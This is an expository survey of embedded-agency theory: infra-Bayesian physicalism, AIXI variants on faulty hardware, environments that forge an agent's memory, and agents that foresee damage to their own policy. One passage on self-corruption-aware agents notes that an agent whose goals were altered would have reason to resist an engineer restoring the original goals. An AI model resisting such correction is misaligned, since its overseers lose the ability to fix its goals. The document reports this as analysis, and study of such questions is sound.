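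The substitution condition is the main test of whether a program runs. Suppose a triple implies that program P doesn't run. Its α then contains elements with different outputs for P, so the rule may swap one for another without eliminating the triple. The hypothesis must then allow the same physical state with a different output for P. If it doesn't, the physical state depended on P, and the transform rejects the distribution.

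### A gate that flips its answer

In a simple example, a universe has one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one gate that displays the output but flips it with probability p. Nothing else in this universe depends on the program. The hypothesis describes the gate correctly and places no constraint on the program's output. Neither Kosoy nor Ogren works through this case, but readers can check it against the definition.

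Here α is {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, and the program fails to run only when α is {0, 1}. Suppose p is 0.01. Let a(0) be the total weight of the triples with α = {0, 1} when the gate displays 0, and a(1) their total weight when it displays 1. The rule that replaces every y with 0 keeps all these triples, and the result must fit a world in which the output is 0, where the gate displays 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. So a(1) is at most 0.01. By the same reasoning, the rule that replaces every y with 1 gives a(0) at most 0.01. The total is at most 0.02, so the program runs with probability at least 0.98.

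The limit can be reached. If the output is 0, a distribution with weight 0.01 on each of the two displays with α = {0, 1}, and the remaining 0.98 on a display of 0 with α = {0}, satisfies both conditions.

For other values of p, the same steps show that the weight on "the program does not run" is at most 2·min(p, 1 − p), so the program runs with probability at least |1 − 2p|. Kosoy and Appel prove a general formula that agrees with this. For a program with two possible outputs, the greatest weight on its not running is 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of physical outcomes that the two outputs produce.

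| Gate | Chance of displaying 1 if the output is 0 | Chance of displaying 1 if the output is 1 | Least probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Flips half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always flips | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gate that flips its output 1 per cent of the time behaves exactly like a machine that copies the answer 98 per cent of the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise, since half the tosses come out right. The program has to run only when the machine copies the answer.

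The gate that always flips never displays the right answer, but the program certainly runs, because the display depends entirely on the output. This gate differs from a sound one only in how the two voltages are labelled. The stuck gate displays the right answer whenever the output happens to be 0, even if the program doesn't run. Running a computation therefore doesn't imply reporting its result correctly, or vice versa. Facebook's core was like the stuck gate for one calculation if it would have returned 0 whatever the whole-number part of 1.1^53 had been, though the comparison is loose because intermediate steps inside the core may still have depended on the correct arithmetic.

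D also determines the lowest possible chance of error in the two-world argument, which is (1 − D)/2. This is 0.01 for a gate known to flip 1 per cent of the time and 0 for one known to flip always. The program runs and displays its answer whether the gate copies or flips, but an agent that doesn't know which of the two the gate does learns nothing from the display.

### Hypotheses that say too little or too much

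Kosoy and Appel give an example that closely resembles the unknown gate. Under one hypothesis the physical state always matches the program's output, and under another it is always the opposite. The program runs for certain under either. If the agent mixes the two equally into a single hypothesis whose physical states record only the display, the program no longer has to run, because the mixture allows the display to be a fair coin toss whatever the output is, as with the gate that flips half the time.

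If the physical state also records which kind of gate it is, it is again certain that the program runs, because the kind of gate and the display together determine the output. A more detailed description can therefore establish that a program runs when a coarser one does not. Kosoy and Appel's agents keep each hypothesis separate and apply the bridge transform to each before mixing. An agent with one hypothesis for a sound computer and another for an inverting one will therefore conclude that its program runs either way, even though it doesn't know which computer it has.

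A hypothesis can also contain too much certainty about mathematics. If it already fixes the program's output at 1, substituting 0 produces something the hypothesis rules out, so no weight can go to "the program does not run", even if the gate's output is random. Kosoy's example is the sum 2 + 2, which the universe always counts as running. The theory needs sets of distributions because with a single distribution, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, almost every program would always count as running. A test with a known answer can reveal how often a gate errs, but not whether the gate ran the test program, because a program whose output is already known counts as running whatever the gate does.

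Kosoy and Appel themselves worry that, on this account, whether a program is running seems to depend on what the agent knows and to have little to do with the machine. They tentatively reply that an agent that has learned some output is part of the universe, so its memory is a physical trace of that output, and another agent who knows the first is rational has to agree. They leave a formal treatment to future work. The reply is weakest when the hardware is bad, because an agent can become certain of a wrong output, and its memory is then not a trace of the right one.

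### Programs that might be running anyway

The gate calculation gives only a minimum. In the theory as Kosoy and Appel first published it, the transform always allows the possibility that a program runs, even if the gate's output is random. They reason that a closer look at the universe might reveal small-scale features that depend on the program. For example, a gate's output could be random while its temperature varied with the correct answer.

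This limits what an agent can want, because the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. Suppose it loses 1 if the program doesn't run and nothing if it does. With p at 0.01, the worst expected loss is 0.02, so repairing the gate would help. Suppose instead that the agent loses 1 if the program runs. The worst expected loss is then 1 for every value of p, because running is always possible, so breaking the gate wouldn't help. In effect, the agent can only have preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

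For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the principle implies that death is the worst possible outcome and that extra copies of the agent can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. A universe with both experiences must be at least as good as a universe with only one, and a universe with neither must be the worst. People can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and Kosoy has called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. One reply she and Appel considered is that nobody can be sure death is the end, so a willingness to die might reflect a belief in something after it.

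The principle conflicts with a standard engineering response to a detected fault, which is to halt the machine. A selfish agent that obeys the principle ranks halting last, below continuing with any malfunction that leaves its program running.

In April 2025 Ogren published a version without the principle, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. This version replaces the original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal, with a conservative one. The conservative transform keeps only the distributions that put as much weight as possible on programs not running, together with whatever the substitution condition then requires. For the gate with p at 0.01, the program now runs with a probability of exactly 0.98, instead of at least 0.98. If the gate tosses a coin, the program doesn't run. An agent that dislikes a program can now gain by breaking the gate, and a selfish agent may prefer a clean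 shutdown to some kinds of malfunction.

The change has a drawback, which Ogren describes in a footnote. Making a hypothesis more specific can add possibilities to the result under the conservative transform, which never happens under the liberal one. For example, suppose a program has two possible outputs in a universe with a single physical state, and a hypothesis says nothing about either. Applying the conservative transform gives the confident conclusion that computation and physics are unconnected, so the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain of the output, the program counts as running, which the earlier result had excluded.

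The same thing happens with a hypothesis that doesn't specify how a gate works. The liberal transform leaves open whether the gate is running the program, while the conservative one rules it out. The liberal answer seems more sensible for an agent that knows little about its own computer, whatever its effects on the agent's preferences.

Kosoy thinks the old principle still contains a truth about learning. She writes that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that a program is not running, which limits the guarantees one can expect. In the gate example, one physical trace that depends on the output is enough to show that the program runs, but to show that it doesn't, the agent would have to examine every feature of the universe at every scale. An agent can therefore find out that its computer is working on a problem, but it can never be quite sure that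 a seemingly dead computer isn't. Even if the agent knew whether the program was running, it still wouldn't know whether the computer's reports were true.

### Is hardware just another part of the world?

Ogren claims that physicalist agents handle embedded agency by default. They have no boundary between agent and environment, so the computer or body that houses the agent is just another part of the universe, and the agent learns about it "the same way as the agent's environment". If this account were complete, Kosoy's requirement that the agent trust its Simulator would seem unnecessary, because the agent could learn how reliable the Simulator was.

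The claim has some support. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy describes somebody throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. Because of Cartesian privilege, an agent like AIXI gives real weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. To a physicalist agent, a camera is an extremely complicated object, so a law of nature that referred to one would be very contrived. A broken sensor can also produce a black image, and the physicalist agent should be much more willing than AIXI to attribute the image to a camera fault. The gate example also supports Ogren, since a hypothesis about physical states can include any value of p.

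However, a footnote to the claim says that formal guarantees and learning still require certain assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory. Another footnote discusses a physicalist agent that cares about suffering. Such an agent may hesitate to run detailed simulations, because a simulated mind counts as existing wherever the universe runs it, even on a computer with an inverted display. This reluctance might interfere with learning, so Ogren suggests letting the agent disregard such harms on "a single trusted computer".

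Kosoy and Appel had already built trust into how the theory evaluates policies. Evaluating a policy requires specifying the situations in which the agent's program is supposed to follow it. They rule out requiring this in every situation, because the agent would then be responsible for copies of itself with fake memories, and no learning guarantee would be possible. Their definition applies the policy to a history only if the universe ran the agent's program at each earlier point in the history and the program produced the recorded action. The computer's reports in the history must also match what the programs really output.

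For example, an agent with an inverting computer asks for the output of P, which is 1, and the computer reports 0. The universe still runs the agent's program, now with a 0 in its history, so the bridge transform counts this copy of the agent as existing. But the policy doesn't apply to the copy, because the report doesn't match the output, so the copy's conduct doesn't affect which policy the theory recommends. Kosoy's later criterion leaves out misled copies in much the same way.

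The trust assumption is also an explicit premise of one of Kosoy and Appel's theorems. The theorem concerns an agent that is separate from its environment but has a general-purpose computer, the setting Kosoy describes to Filan as the starting point for physicalism. Kosoy and Appel prove that the physicalist way of evaluating a policy gives the same loss as the ordinary way in this setting, assuming that the other programs' outputs are independent of the agent's choices and that, in every history the hypothesis allows, the computer's reports agree with the outputs the hypothesis assigns. The theorem shows that the theory reproduces familiar results where it should, but it does not address whether the agent learns.

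All of this could change, since Kosoy and Appel described their rule for applying policies as tentative, with only one result in its favour. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, calls the whole framework "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy and Appel also left open exactly how reports have to match outputs, so a designer could accept any report as a match. The computer would then be an ordinary part of the environment, as Ogren's claim suggests, but the policy would also cover the misled copies, and the two-world argument would apply to them.

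Ogren and Kosoy are mostly talking about different kinds of learning. Kosoy's criterion covers only learning about computation. The reliability of a processor is a fact about physics, which she leaves to the agent's prior. Ogren's claim requires only that the agent can revise its opinion of the processor as evidence comes in, and no theorem guarantees that this opinion will end up correct. If the agent learns about its hardware in the same way as its environment, the guarantee for hardware is no better than the one for the environment, and for a physicalist agent there is not yet any guarantee. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework.

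The remaining difference between hardware and weather counts against the claim, because a hardware fault can interfere with the agent's reasoning about that fault, which a storm doesn't usually do. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that its computer is sound and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its output is inverted. The computer reports that a program outputs 1, the agent bets on 1, and it loses. The loss should show the agent that the computer is inverted, since a sound computer would have won the bet. But if the same fault also inverts the record of the result, the agent stores a win, and its confidence that the computer is sound rises from 90 per cent to 100.

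Under a better hypothesis, an inverted computer also inverts its record of bets. The agent can represent this, but a recorded win then fits a working computer and an inverted one equally well, so its confidence stays at 90 per cent however often it bets. It avoids false certainty but learns nothing from betting. To learn whether its computer is inverted, it would need some effect of losing money that the fault doesn't also invert, such as running out of money to bet with.

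## AIXI and related agents on hardware that alters actions, beliefs or memory

No physicalist agent has a learning guarantee yet, but there are proofs of what Hutter's AIXI learns. Researchers have also built variants for worlds that can interfere with the agent. Such an agent can learn about some hardware faults as it would any other fact, but other faults damage the learning itself.

### What AIXI is and what it learns

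AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value. Each environment takes the agent's actions as input and gives probabilities for the percepts that follow, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. An environment ν starts with weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI's belief is the mixture

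ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ∑ 2^−K(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where the a's are actions, the e's are percepts, and the sum runs over all the environments. The actions enter as given, and AIXI assigns them no probabilities. On each turn it takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward under ξ. The formula assumes that it will choose every later action in the same way.

The mixture extends Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting any series of symbols by weighing all programs that might produce it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the correct ones on all computable patterns. For AIXI, suppose that the true environment is deterministic and has a program of k bits. Whatever the actions, the mixture gives the true series of percepts a probability of at least 2^−k. If pₜ is the probability that AIXI gave to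 the percept that came on turn t, then

∑ (1 − pₜ) ≤ ∑ ln(1/pₜ) ≤ k ln 2.

For a 1,000-bit environment, AIXI's prediction errors over its whole life total at most 693, so nearly all of its predictions are almost perfect.

This is weaker than a learning guarantee, because it covers only the consequences of actions that AIXI takes. AIXI may settle on a mediocre action and never discover a better one. Its hypothesis class is also full of traps, so no agent could have vanishing regret in every environment in the class.

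The bound assumes that the machine computes ξ exactly. No physical machine can do this, because ξ is not computable, so the trust assumption is strictly false for AIXI on any real computer. The remaining question is which departures from exact computation matter.

### A faulty actuator and a faulty comparison

The two levers in the bandit example have expected losses of 0.3 and 0.5, which correspond to average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose AIXI has seen many results from both when its actuator, which moves the levers, starts pulling the wrong one on 10 per cent of turns. AIXI's history records the lever it chose. Choosing the better lever now gives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, and choosing the worse one gives 0.52.

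AIXI can learn these two numbers like any others, because the levers and the actuator together form an environment already in its class. The program for this environment is only slightly longer than the one for the levers alone. AIXI doesn't need to know that it has an actuator. It still earns 0.02 less than it would on a sound machine, but no policy that has to use this actuator can do better, so its regret relative to those policies is zero.

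The same defect has very different effects elsewhere in the machine:

| Fault | Estimated reward for choosing the better and the worse lever | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Actuator pulls the wrong lever on 10% of turns | 0.68 and 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Actuator always pulls the wrong lever | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Machine always picks the action with the lower estimate | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
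| Machine always swaps the two estimates | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.50 |

If an actuator always pulls the wrong lever, AIXI eventually stops losing reward, because it learns to choose the worse lever in order to get the better one. But if the computer's comparison of the actions' estimated values is inverted, AIXI loses 0.2 reward on every turn forever. More evidence only makes it surer of its estimates, which the machine still uses to pick the wrong action. AIXI could give weight to an environment that contains a computer with this defect, but the inverted comparison would still be applied to the resulting estimates.

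A hardware fault can make AIXI act badly while its predictions stay accurate. The bound on AIXI's total prediction error holds for every sequence of actions, including actions chosen by a faulty comparison. An AIXI with that fault therefore correctly predicts that the lever it is about to pull will yield 0.5. When the machine swaps the estimates, the predictions are wrong too.

### The objection of 2014

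In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued that AIXI is not an ideal for agents built from physical parts. They tested AIXI-tl, a computable version that is optimal in a certain sense among agents with limited running time and program length. In their game, a robot carries an item worth $1 and a trader carries items worth $100. The trader will swap only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a short program that plainly commits it to the trade.

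A few lines of fixed code can win this game, but AIXI-tl never does, however long it trains, because it controls only its output register and cannot rewrite its own program. The critics argued similarly that AIXI would give up nothing to stop a cosmic ray from damaging the code that does its reasoning, because its formula assumes it will go on being AIXI. They added that it might even drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen.

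Some defenders blamed AIXI-tl's wiring and suggested that a designer could connect its output to its program store so that it could rewrite itself. Critics answered that the machine would stop being AIXI-tl after one step, so the proofs about AIXI-tl would no longer apply. Another proposal kept AIXI-tl on a protected virtual machine, let it write programs for the robot, and reloaded it from a backup after each one. The proofs would still apply, but the backup would have to be trusted, and the world could damage it too.

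Other defenders pointed out that AIXI's class already contains many environments that tamper with actions, such as one where, after a certain date, choosing left has the effect of choosing right. The class also contains environments that ignore AIXI's output from some moment on and let a successor program control the robot, so AIXI could in principle reason about its own replacement. The critics replied that such a hypothesis has to gain weight before the first replacement, when AIXI has no evidence for it. The successor must also be computable, which AIXI isn't.

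Another reply compared AIXI with children, who also know little about their brains and survive through pain and supervision. An engineer could likewise punish AIXI for risking its hardware. This is sensible advice for training a robot, but the engineer must supply what the theory lacks. The defenders are right about changes to an action after AIXI has chosen it, as the actuator example shows, but they have no comparable answer for damage to the reasoning that chooses it.

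*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses another MIRI example, in which a box holds ten prizes. An agent may take one prize, or take all ten by running a very long computation, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent's processor. Wyeth finds this example weak because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs will learn which ones make it hot, and if it doesn't control them, the test is unfair. He suggests a harder version in which overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent didn't intend. He agrees that AIXI would fail to learn in this version, because it plans its later actions and never predicts them.

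### When the record shows actions that AIXI did not choose

Wyeth's simplest case, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The robot gets a reward of 4 a day outside. Inside the room, a green button gives a reward of 10 and a red one gives 0, but on nine days out of ten the radiation makes the robot press red whatever it has chosen. Suppose that the history records the button pressed, not the button chosen. AIXI correctly learns that green gives 10 and red gives 0. It plans to go in and press green, expects 10, and gets 1 on average. It treats the red presses in its history as if someone else had made them by mistake, so it has no evidence against its plan and makes the same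 one the next day.

If the history had recorded the choice, this case would have been like the actuator case. AIXI would have learned that choosing green in that room gives an average reward of 1, and it would have stayed outside.

Wyeth and Hutter's remedy is an agent that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. On every turn, it ignores the recorded actions and works out from its percepts what it must have chosen on each earlier turn. The robot then finds that it always chose green in the room and was rewarded on one day in ten. Wyeth proved that when a fault alters hardened AIXI's actions, each series of percepts is as probable as it would be for ordinary AIXI in an environment that includes the fault. This holds for any fault that a program can describe. If the percepts also show the agent what its body did, it can compare that with what it chose.

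He argues that this should also deal with the anvil. Engineers would first interfere harmlessly with the agent's hardware and let the agent watch its actions change. It could then learn how physical events disturb its actions and infer that a falling anvil would disturb them permanently. The agent would learn that some events stop its choices from having any effect, but it would never come to believe that its choices depend on a brain.

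Hardened AIXI relies heavily on its own arithmetic because it must correctly recompute every past choice. If a stray particle once made the machine pick red, but a correct recalculation gives green, the agent treats the difference as outside interference that it can learn to expect. A persistent fault could affect both calculations and go undetected, as in any comparison of repeated calculations.

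### Predicting actions and percepts together

An agent could also predict its own actions instead of reconstructing them. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution for the alternating sequence of actions and percepts. A hypothesis gains weight for predicting the agent's last action, just as it does for predicting the last percept, so the agent's actions become evidence about its world.

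This makes the problem unrealizable, because no hypothesis in AIXI's class generates the full series. The class contains only environments that programs can approximate, and the agent's own choices are harder to compute than any of them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

That assumption let them use an older result about prediction. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff induction can learn a rule that governs only part of a series. In their example, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits, but Solomonoff's guarantee applies only if the whole series comes from a computable distribution.

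The answer depends on whether the universal distribution is normalised, which means rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 on each turn so that they add up to 1. Without normalisation, the distribution reserves some probability for the series ending, because some programs halt or run forever without printing anything more. As a result, there are series in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, but the distribution's probability for the right even bit does not converge to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised probability of the right bit converges to 1 wherever a computable rule correctly predicts the next bit. The rule must either predict or decline to predict at every point in the actual series, but it need not be defined on other series.

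Wyeth and Hutter read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. Their results are:

- Without normalisation, joint AIXI can fail in an environment that merely echoes each action. For some series of actions, its probability for the whole series of correct percepts goes to zero.
- AIXI's own mixture always keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, so joint AIXI's belief cannot match AIXI's even up to a constant factor. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse also fails.
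- With normalisation, joint AIXI's probability for the next correct percept converges to 1 whatever the actions, in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. The negative result also has limits, because the harmful series of actions cannot be computable, and joint AIXI might never produce such a series if it chose its own actions.

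The proof by Lattimore and colleagues relied on a theorem they knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of the theorem, so they proved convergence differently and added convergence rates. For a rule with a program of k bits, the sum of the squared errors is at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. Each extra bit in the program at least quadruples this bound, but adds only 0.69 to the bound on AIXI's total error. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a much smaller bound is possible in general.

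Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum of the unsquared errors can grow slowly without limit on some histories, even when the correct answer is always 0. The sum stays finite if the predictor takes the free part of the series as input, as AIXI does with its actions, and doesn't try to explain it. In the worst case, an agent that predicts its own actions therefore learns about its environment more slowly than one that takes them as input. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also think that the failure without normalisation occurs for only some versions of the universal distribution, so joint AIXI's failure may depend on which version it uses.

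The positive theorem holds for every sequence of actions, including those that a broken processor picks. It requires only that the record shows the actions the environment received and that the machine computes the normalised probabilities correctly. Its guarantee for Joint AIXI's predictions can therefore hold despite any fault in how the agent chooses actions, but it doesn't cover faults in how the agent computes those predictions.

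### Agents that can contain themselves

The mismatch between AIXI and its hypotheses disappears if both can use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the oracle. It randomises some of its answers to avoid contradictions. An AIXI-like agent with access to the oracle can belong to its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embedded agency, partly because a program can approximate at least one such oracle, improving its answers as it runs.

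In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth uses such an oracle to define self-reflective AIXI. This agent also has a single distribution over actions and percepts, but it plans only one step ahead. For each available action, it calculates the total reward it expects from taking that action now, given how it is likely to behave afterwards. In the radiation example, self-reflective AIXI predicts that if it goes in, it will press red on nine days out of ten, so it expects a reward of 1 a day there and stays outside. It does this without recalculating its past choices.

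Wyeth distinguishes two kinds of hardware fault. When the agent is out of control, the executed action doesn't depend on its choice, so all choices are equally good. When the hardware is noisy, it switches the chosen action to another with a small probability, and the agent should choose the action it wants. If the environment, the policy and the fault are all computable with the oracle, the hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis and the agent's predictions converge. To show that the agent's choices also become nearly optimal, Wyeth assumes that the fault always gives every action at least some minimum probability of being executed, so the noise causes exploration that the agent might not do by itself.

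Self-reflective AIXI handles an inverted actuator badly. In the two-lever example, it would see that the better lever gives a reward of 0.7 and select it, but the actuator would pull the other one. The agent would learn to predict this correctly, but would keep selecting the better lever and receiving 0.5. Hardened AIXI would learn to select the worse lever and receive 0.7. Wyeth finds the behaviour of his self-reflective agent reasonable because he thinks a decision theory should name the action one wants when one is in control.

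An agent that predicts its own behaviour also risks passing up a good option because it doubts that it will follow through. Wyeth gives the example of an agent on an island that swims well enough to reach a better island, but could also let itself sink once in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.9, arriving 1 and drowning 0. An agent that plans its later actions jumps in, because it plans to swim. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its later actions instead, so it jumps only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that it will swim. If it starts at 80 per cent, it stays ashore and never learns that it would have reached the better island.

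Designers could build the agent to trust itself, but then it couldn't reason about faults in its later actions. Wyeth looked for a compromise, in which the agent assigns high probability, but not certainty, to the hypothesis that its environment is as supposed and that it will keep following its policy. He tried to prove that an agent with enough of this trust is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment. A later note on the post marks the theorem as "currently broken" because the agent may underrate actions it doesn't normally take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

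In this failed theorem, trust is a probability about the agent's later actions, and evidence can lower it. The theorem assumes, regardless of the evidence, that this probability is calculated correctly.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops self-predicting agents for a different purpose, to reason about other agents that run similar algorithms. Each hypothesis models a whole universe, jointly describing the agent's percepts, its actions and how it learns. If the true universe is in the hypothesis class, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Reflective oracles make it possible to build agents that meet this condition.

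One of these universes could contain a worn actuator or a processor that sometimes picks the wrong action. It could even contain a processor that updates beliefs wrongly, since a universe describes how the agent learns. But the convergence result covers beliefs that follow Bayes's rule exactly. If the processor breaks that rule, the theorem describes what an ideal observer with the same evidence would come to believe, and the faulty machine may believe something else.

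### Memory that the world can rewrite

All these agents learn from a history, which a real machine must store in memory. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies what happens when the environment can change that memory. In its model, the environment's output on each turn becomes the agent's entire memory for the next. Some environments only add the latest action and observation to the old memory, while others may write anything. The agent has unlimited computing power, and nothing can alter its program.

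A deterministic agent can detect some changes to its memory by feeding the remembered observations into its own policy and comparing the results with the remembered actions. If its memory contains an action it would not have taken, something has changed the record. Hardened AIXI uses the same calculation, but trusts the remembered percepts and discards the remembered actions.

An environment can easily avoid this test. Suppose it runs for ten turns without tampering, then erases the last five turns from the agent's memory and alters the last observation that remains. The agent chose all the remaining actions before it saw that observation, so they still match its policy. If the environment keeps repeating this, then after 1,000 turns the agent remembers 500, and its memory contains 100 forged observations that it can't detect.

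A reliable clock would reveal the missing turns, but the environment could write a false history of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that how well this deception works depends on the agent's goal. An agent that seeks accurate predictions settles into predictable behaviour once it understands its surroundings. The environment can then replace a history of constant 0s with one of constant 1s, and back again, filling in the actions that the agent would have taken. Reward-seeking agents like AIXI are vulnerable to the same deception because they stop exploring in some environments. Encrypting the memory would help only where the environment lets the agent write to it.

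A knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring argue that its actions cannot remain predictable, so an environment can fool it only finitely many times if the agent also has a reliable clock. They admit they haven't ruled out forgeries that systematically rewrite a real history. The defence also requires an agent whose behaviour no program can predict. An agent on a real computer runs a program, so an attacker with a copy of that program and a faster machine could work out the agent's actions and forge a history that matches them.

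### Why forgetting can call for randomness

Orseau and Ring also prove that in some environments every deterministic agent does much worse than one that acts at random. A simple version of their construction has two buttons, left and right. On the first two turns, the agent gets no reward and the environment resets its memory to "no reward". The environment also records which button the agent pressed on turn 2. From turn 3 on, pressing that button again gives a reward of 0 and resets the memory to "no reward", while pressing the other gives a reward of 1 and sets the memory to "reward".

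Suppose that a deterministic agent presses left when its memory reads "no reward". It presses left on turn 2. Its memory is the same on turn 3, so it presses left again, gets nothing, and repeats this forever, earning 0. An agent that always presses right does no better. An agent that tosses a coin on every turn switches buttons half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

A cleverer use of chance does better still, by a calculation that isn't in Orseau and Ring's paper. Let the agent press right with probability q when its memory reads "no reward", and always press left when it reads "reward". If it pressed right on turn 2, it sooner or later presses left by chance, gets a reward, and then earns 1 on every turn. If it pressed left on turn 2, it earns q/(1 + q) on average. Altogether this comes to

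q · 1 + (1 − q) · q/(1 + q) = 2q/(1 + q),

which is about 0.995 when q is 0.99. At q = 1 the agent is deterministic again and earns 0, because the accident that it relied on can no longer happen. So no value of q is best for the long-run average.

The agent needs randomness here because it must press different buttons on turns that look identical to it. A reliable count of the turns would work just as well, since the agent could press left on turn 2 and right on every later turn. Randomness can thus replace a trusted part, but it complicates the test for forged memories. That test compares the record with what the agent would have done, and a random policy doesn't determine a single action. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent that acts at random could check its past.

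They also ask what an agent should believe if it knows that its memory may be false. The agent cannot tell how many turns have passed, and its past choices depended on memories it no longer has. Their tentative formula considers every environment, length of time and series of actions that could have led to the present memory. For example, an agent whose memory holds ten 1s might be in a world where memory records its button presses, or in one where memory fills with 1s whatever it does. If the two worlds start with equal weight, the formula gives the second 1,024 times the weight of the first, because all 1,024 possible series of presses lead to ten 1s in the second world and only one does in the first.

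The agent would then doubt that it had ever pressed the button, even if its policy required pressing it. The formula treats all past series of actions as equally likely so that the agent doesn't have to simulate itself in every possible past. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no single right way to assign these probabilities. If so, unlimited computing power wouldn't settle how far an agent should trust its memory.

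### Foreseeing damage to one's own policy

The discussion of memory so far has assumed that the agent's program stays intact. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) drops that assumption. In its model, the agent's policy on the next turn depends on its current policy, its action and the state of the world, so an action can damage the policy.

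A self-corruption unaware agent evaluates a policy as if it would follow that policy forever, whereas a self-corruption aware agent accounts for changes the world may make to the policy after the agent adopts it.

Suppose an agent has ten days to work and normally earns 3 a day. It can earn 5 on the first day by running its processor hot, but the heat damages its policy, which then earns only 1 a day. The unaware agent values the hot start at 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 and the cool start at 10 × 3 = 30, so it runs hot and earns only 14 in total. The aware agent values the hot start at 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, so it chooses the cool start.

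AIXI is unaware because its formula assumes that AIXI will make every later choice. Practical learning algorithms divide in the same way. Everitt and Hutter find that off-policy algorithms, which estimate how good a situation is if the agent acts optimally from then on, are usually unaware. On-policy algorithms, which estimate how good a situation is given how the agent really behaves, appear to be aware in at least some settings.

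Awareness gives an agent a reason to protect its hardware, which MIRI's critics found missing in AIXI. It does not help the agent find an existing fault. The machine still has to predict that heat will damage the policy and work out that 14 is less than 30, and the same faulty comparison that picked the wrong lever would pick the hot start here. An aware agent also judges every change by its current goals. If a flipped bit has altered those goals, the agent has a reason, which an unaware agent lacks, to resist an engineer trying to restore the original ones.

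## Learning from reports that are sometimes wrong

Most real machines are right nearly all the time, so one natural way to weaken the trust assumption is to assume only a limit on how often their reports are wrong. Learning theorists have worked with such limits since the 1980s. Their theorems assume that the learner runs correctly even though its data may be corrupted, so they don't cover an agent whose every computation is suspect. They fit an embedded agent best if one part of its machine produces doubtful reports and a separate, reliable part learns from them, like a faulty Simulator attached to a reliable Learner in Kosoy's design.

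### Random errors

Suppose the Learner wants a rule that predicts which programs in some family output 1. The Simulator runs randomly drawn programs and reports their outputs, but flips each report independently with probability η. The true rule then disagrees with a fraction η of the reports, while a rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of the programs disagrees with η + ε(1 − 2η) of them. If η is below a half, noise shrinks the gap between the two rules, but the true rule still has the fewest disagreements in the long run. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) showed that choosing the rule that agrees with the most reports is enough to learn from such data.

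The noise shrinks the lead by a factor of 1 − 2η, and a narrower lead takes more examples to detect, so the required sample grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.04 when η is 0.01, 25 when η is 0.4, and 2,500 when η is 0.49. The learner doesn't have to know η, only that it is below a half, because Angluin and Laird's method can then estimate it from the data. Without that bound, the learner could not tell a machine that is usually right from one that usually inverts its reports, and the two-world argument would apply.

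Noise can also make the calculation harder. Finding the rule that disagrees with the data least often is intractable in general, though Angluin and Laird give an efficient method for some classes of logical formulas. Other rules depend on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. These are easy to learn from clean data, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from noisy data.

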